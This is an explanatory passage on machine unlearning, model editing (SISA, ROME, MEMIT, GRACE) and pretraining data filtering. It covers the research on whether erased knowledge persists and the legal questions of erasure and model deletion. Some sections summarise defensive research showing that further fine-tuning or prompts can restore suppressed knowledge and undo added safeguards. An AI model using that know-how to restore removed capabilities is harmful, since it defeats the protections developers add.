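Retraining from scratch without the letter is exact by definition. If the letter was used only in fine-tuning, the developer can return to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning on the other 19,999 letters, which takes about three GPU-hours by the earlier estimate. If the letter was in the base model's training data, retraining a model with 70 billion weights would cost almost $9 million by the same estimate.

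Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA training to make deletion cheaper. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. For a model that only has to label letters, it would work like this:

1. The developer divides the 20,000 letters into 20 shards of 1,000 and trains a separate model on each.
2. Within each shard, the developer adds the letters in 50 slices of 20 and saves the model before each new slice.
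3. All 20 models label every incoming letter, and the majority decides.
4. To delete a letter, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last version saved before that letter's slice.

One deletion therefore requires retraining on at most about a twentieth of the data. But each model also learns from far fewer examples. If 40 of the 20,000 letters use the unusual word for "child", each model trains on about two of them, so sharding could worsen the fault the office wants to fix.

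Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each. They processed 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as by full retraining, and 18 deletions from the SVHN image dataset 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image task, processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model reduced that drop to about 2 points. Thirty-nine randomly placed deletions affect about 17 of the 20 shards on average, so little retraining is avoided.

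SISA is also hard to apply to large language models. Developers have to adopt it before training, so it can't help with models already trained without it. It also combines the outputs of several models by vote, which works for labels, but there may be no majority when each model writes a different text.

### Approximate methods and what they trade away

Most unlearning methods for language models therefore adjust the existing weights. *K-Bench* (2026) describes several. Some raise the model's loss on the material it should forget, some train it to answer that it doesn't know, and others leave the weights alone and intervene while the model is running. A common objective for changing the weights is to minimise

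L(retain) − λ · L(forget).

Training minimises L(retain) − λL(forget), where L(retain) is the average loss on a sample of material the model should keep and L(forget) is the loss on the material to remove. Subtracting L(forget) lowers the total when the model predicts the unwanted material badly, and λ sets how much that counts.

Suppose the model gives each token of the unwanted text a probability of 0.5. Lowering this to 0.01 raises the forget loss from 0.69 to 4.61. With λ at 0.1, this improves the objective by 0.39, enough to offset an increase in the retain loss of up to 0.39. An increase that large would mean the model typically gave the right next token in ordinary text about a third less probability than before. The forget loss also has no upper limit, so continuing to raise it can ruin the model's general abilities. With a small λ, the model may hardly forget anything.

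The retain sample protects only the knowledge and behaviour it covers. If it contains no letters in a minority language, the objective doesn't penalise damage to the model's understanding of that language.

### Changing one fact with ROME

Model editing aims to replace a single fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), and their example moves the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, to Paris. They traced the recall of facts to the middle layers by restoring activations in damaged runs. ROME treats one table of weights in such a layer as a memory. The table's input, called a key, represents a subject, and its output, called a value, contributes what the model recalls about that subject. ROME replaces the table W with

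Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

- k\* is the key for the Space Needle. ROME averages the activations at the last token of the name over a set of short texts that end with it.
- v\* is the new value. ROME searches for one that makes the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
- Wk\* is the value that the old table returns, so v\* − Wk\* is the correction needed.
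- C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from directions that other subjects use heavily.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.
- Λ is the correction, scaled so that the new table Ŵ returns exactly v\* for the key k\*.

The added term is "rank-one", meaning that it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. These two lists determine the term completely, but it can change every weight in the table.

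A table with one row shows how an edit can affect other subjects. Let the table W be (3, −4) and the edited subject's key be (0.6, 0.8). The old output is 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4, and the edit should change it to 0.6. If ordinary text uses both directions equally, the new table is (4.2, −2.4). It returns 0.6 for the edited subject, but another subject with the key (1, 0) now gets 4.2 instead of 3. If ordinary text uses the first direction more, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the new table is about (3.41, −1.81) and the other subject gets about 3.41. The damage is smaller but remains because the two keys overlap.

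ROME needs a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The income limit is €12,000", so it doesn't work on a tendency to distrust certain letters.

### Related facts and repeated edits

If the developer changes the income limit to €14,000, the model should also conclude that someone earning €13,000 now qualifies. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences with 5,000 edits. After an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, they checked six things:

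- whether the new sibling also has Prince as a sibling
- whether the model can state the professions of Prince's siblings
- whether it can name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- whether the change also applies to his full name, Prince Roger Nelson
- whether his existing sister is still his sister
- whether his mother is still the same person.

In tests on five language models, three popular editing methods usually changed the target fact but often failed to update other facts that follow from it. Larger models handled these consequences better. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored higher than any of the three methods, though it was still far from perfect. The office should therefore keep the income limit in the model's prompt, where an auditor can also read it.

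Repeated edits cause further damage. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made up to 1,000 successive edits to two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. With ROME, almost every new edit worked at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and some of its general ability. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits in, a single edit erased nearly all the earlier ones and left the model unable to do ordinary language tasks. Such edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

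### Editing under realistic tests

Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96% for single edits to a model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported an average success rate of 38.5% when they used editing to correct a Llama 2 model's wrong answers. Their questions were only slightly harder than those in older tests, and most of the gap came from how the earlier studies had scored answers.

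The older tests used teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct beginning of the answer even if it wrote something else. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with "Pablo", the tester replaces "Pablo" with "Horacio" and has the model predict the next token. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any later errors. Real users can't do either, because they don't know the answer.

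The table gives results for the Llama 2 model. The last two columns come from a realistic test after 1,000 successive edits.

| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | Edits that still work after 1,000 | Unrelated knowledge intact after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (constrained fine-tuning) | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT (ROME spread over several layers) | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
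| MEND (a second network predicts the change) | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE (added memory) | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE (added memory) | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. GRACE left unrelated knowledge untouched but corrected hardly anything. With FT-M, about half the corrections held, but the model lost most of its unrelated knowledge. Larger models or newer methods may do better, but a developer who reports a 96% success rate for an edit should have to explain how it scored the answers.

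### Whether the knowledge has gone

A model that no longer answers a question may still contain the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this by retraining unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then asking about other lost facts that nobody could guess from the first ones. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining hadn't supplied those facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

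*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after unlearning. They were nearly identical through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged only near the output, which suggests that the model still represented the information but had stopped expressing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that further training on harmless data that contains none of the target material tends to bring unlearned content back.

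*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined erasure in networks that had learned logical clauses. Later training on unrelated clauses consistently moved the weights along the same line as the original erasure. Random changes to the weights, disturbing a shallow erasure, therefore don't fully explain why the networks recovered what had been erased. It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models.

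Trained dispositions can partly persist through retraining. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network relearned suppressed grammar rules much faster than a new network learned them, although much longer fine-tuning removed this advantage.

Even if nobody attacks the office's model, fine-tuning it on new letters in September could unintentionally restore a prejudice that the developer suppressed in March. The developer should therefore repeat the tests for old faults after every round of training.

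### Filtering the data before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a model's training data to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. They used relatively harmless biology questions as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword search first passed the documents that contained fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the total. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

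They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search caught, 8.42% of those in the main training stage. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the biology questions, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid the added safeguards.

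O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not many in absolute terms. Filtered models could also use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the activations that unwanted material produces, helped against this. However, no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both kinds of attack together.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies. Models trained on data without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into producing it than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs specific documents to learn a scientific fact but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost any text. A prejudice against certain applicants is probably more like rudeness than like a scientific fact.

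*DETER* (2026) actively suppresses a subject during training. In tests on medicine with models of up to 1 billion weights, this did more than filtering alone to make the knowledge hard to acquire later.

Both methods can prevent a fault but can't correct one in a trained model. A developer has to know what to exclude before training begins, and someone who finds the fault after release would have to bear the full cost of retraining from scratch to benefit from a filter.

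### What policy asks of unlearning

Bogen and colleagues argue that lawmakers and researchers expect unlearning to solve problems it can't. They distinguish removal from suppression. Removal takes data out of the training set and so out of the model, while suppression makes certain outputs less likely, and doing one doesn't guarantee the other.

In privacy cases, a person may want her data removed from a model because she never agreed to its use. Suppression doesn't meet that demand, because her data still influences the weights. Even exact removal might not keep her information private, because a model that has learned from people like her could still infer her health from her age and address. Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR's right to erasure applies to trained models.

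Copyright raises a similar difficulty. CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw something like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs of the character. A broad filter might prevent this, but it would also block lawful parodies, and no unlearning method can distinguish a parody from an infringement.

Unlearning is hard to use for safety because dangerous knowledge often consists of harmless parts. Removing everything that could help someone make a toxic molecule might mean removing school chemistry. A model can also reason about unlearned material if the user supplies it, as O'Brien and colleagues later observed with their filtered models.

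Some aims require only suppression, as Bogen and colleagues accept. In a 2019 case, the CJEU required Google to stop showing certain links in searches for a person's name on the EU versions of its search engine. Google didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying information, but it had to prevent users in the EU from reaching the links through such a search, or at least "seriously discourage" them. A court could judge a language model's filters by the same standard, asking whether the developer had taken reasonable steps.

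That reply is convincing when the harm comes from what users see and the developer runs the model on its own machines. It is much weaker for open-weight models, whose users can leave out the filter or train the suppressed material back in. It also doesn't help people who, like the former applicant, object to the use of their data rather than to any output. In her case, the developer can meet the objection exactly with three GPU-hours of computation.

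### Orders to delete a model

Regulators who find that a company obtained training data unlawfully may seek the deletion of the whole model, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. In copyright cases, where courts can order the destruction of infringing material, lawyers also call it model destruction. Deleting the whole model takes away what the company gained from the data, and nobody has to find out which weights the data affected.

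Deleting a whole model is a severe remedy, because a model learns from many people's data. Bogen and colleagues think the GDPR probably doesn't extend to erasing an entire model at one person's request. The case for deletion is stronger if most of the data was unlawful, or if the company can't identify which part was.

People who had no part in the violation also lose the model. If a regulator ordered the developer to delete the base model, the benefits office would lose the version fine-tuned on its letters. It could cheaply fine-tune another base model, but it would have to test the result from the beginning.

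Like a recall, deletion can't remove copies of the weights that others have downloaded. If a deletion order names only the released model, the developer could keep the versions fine-tuned from it, or resume training from a copy saved the day before the release.
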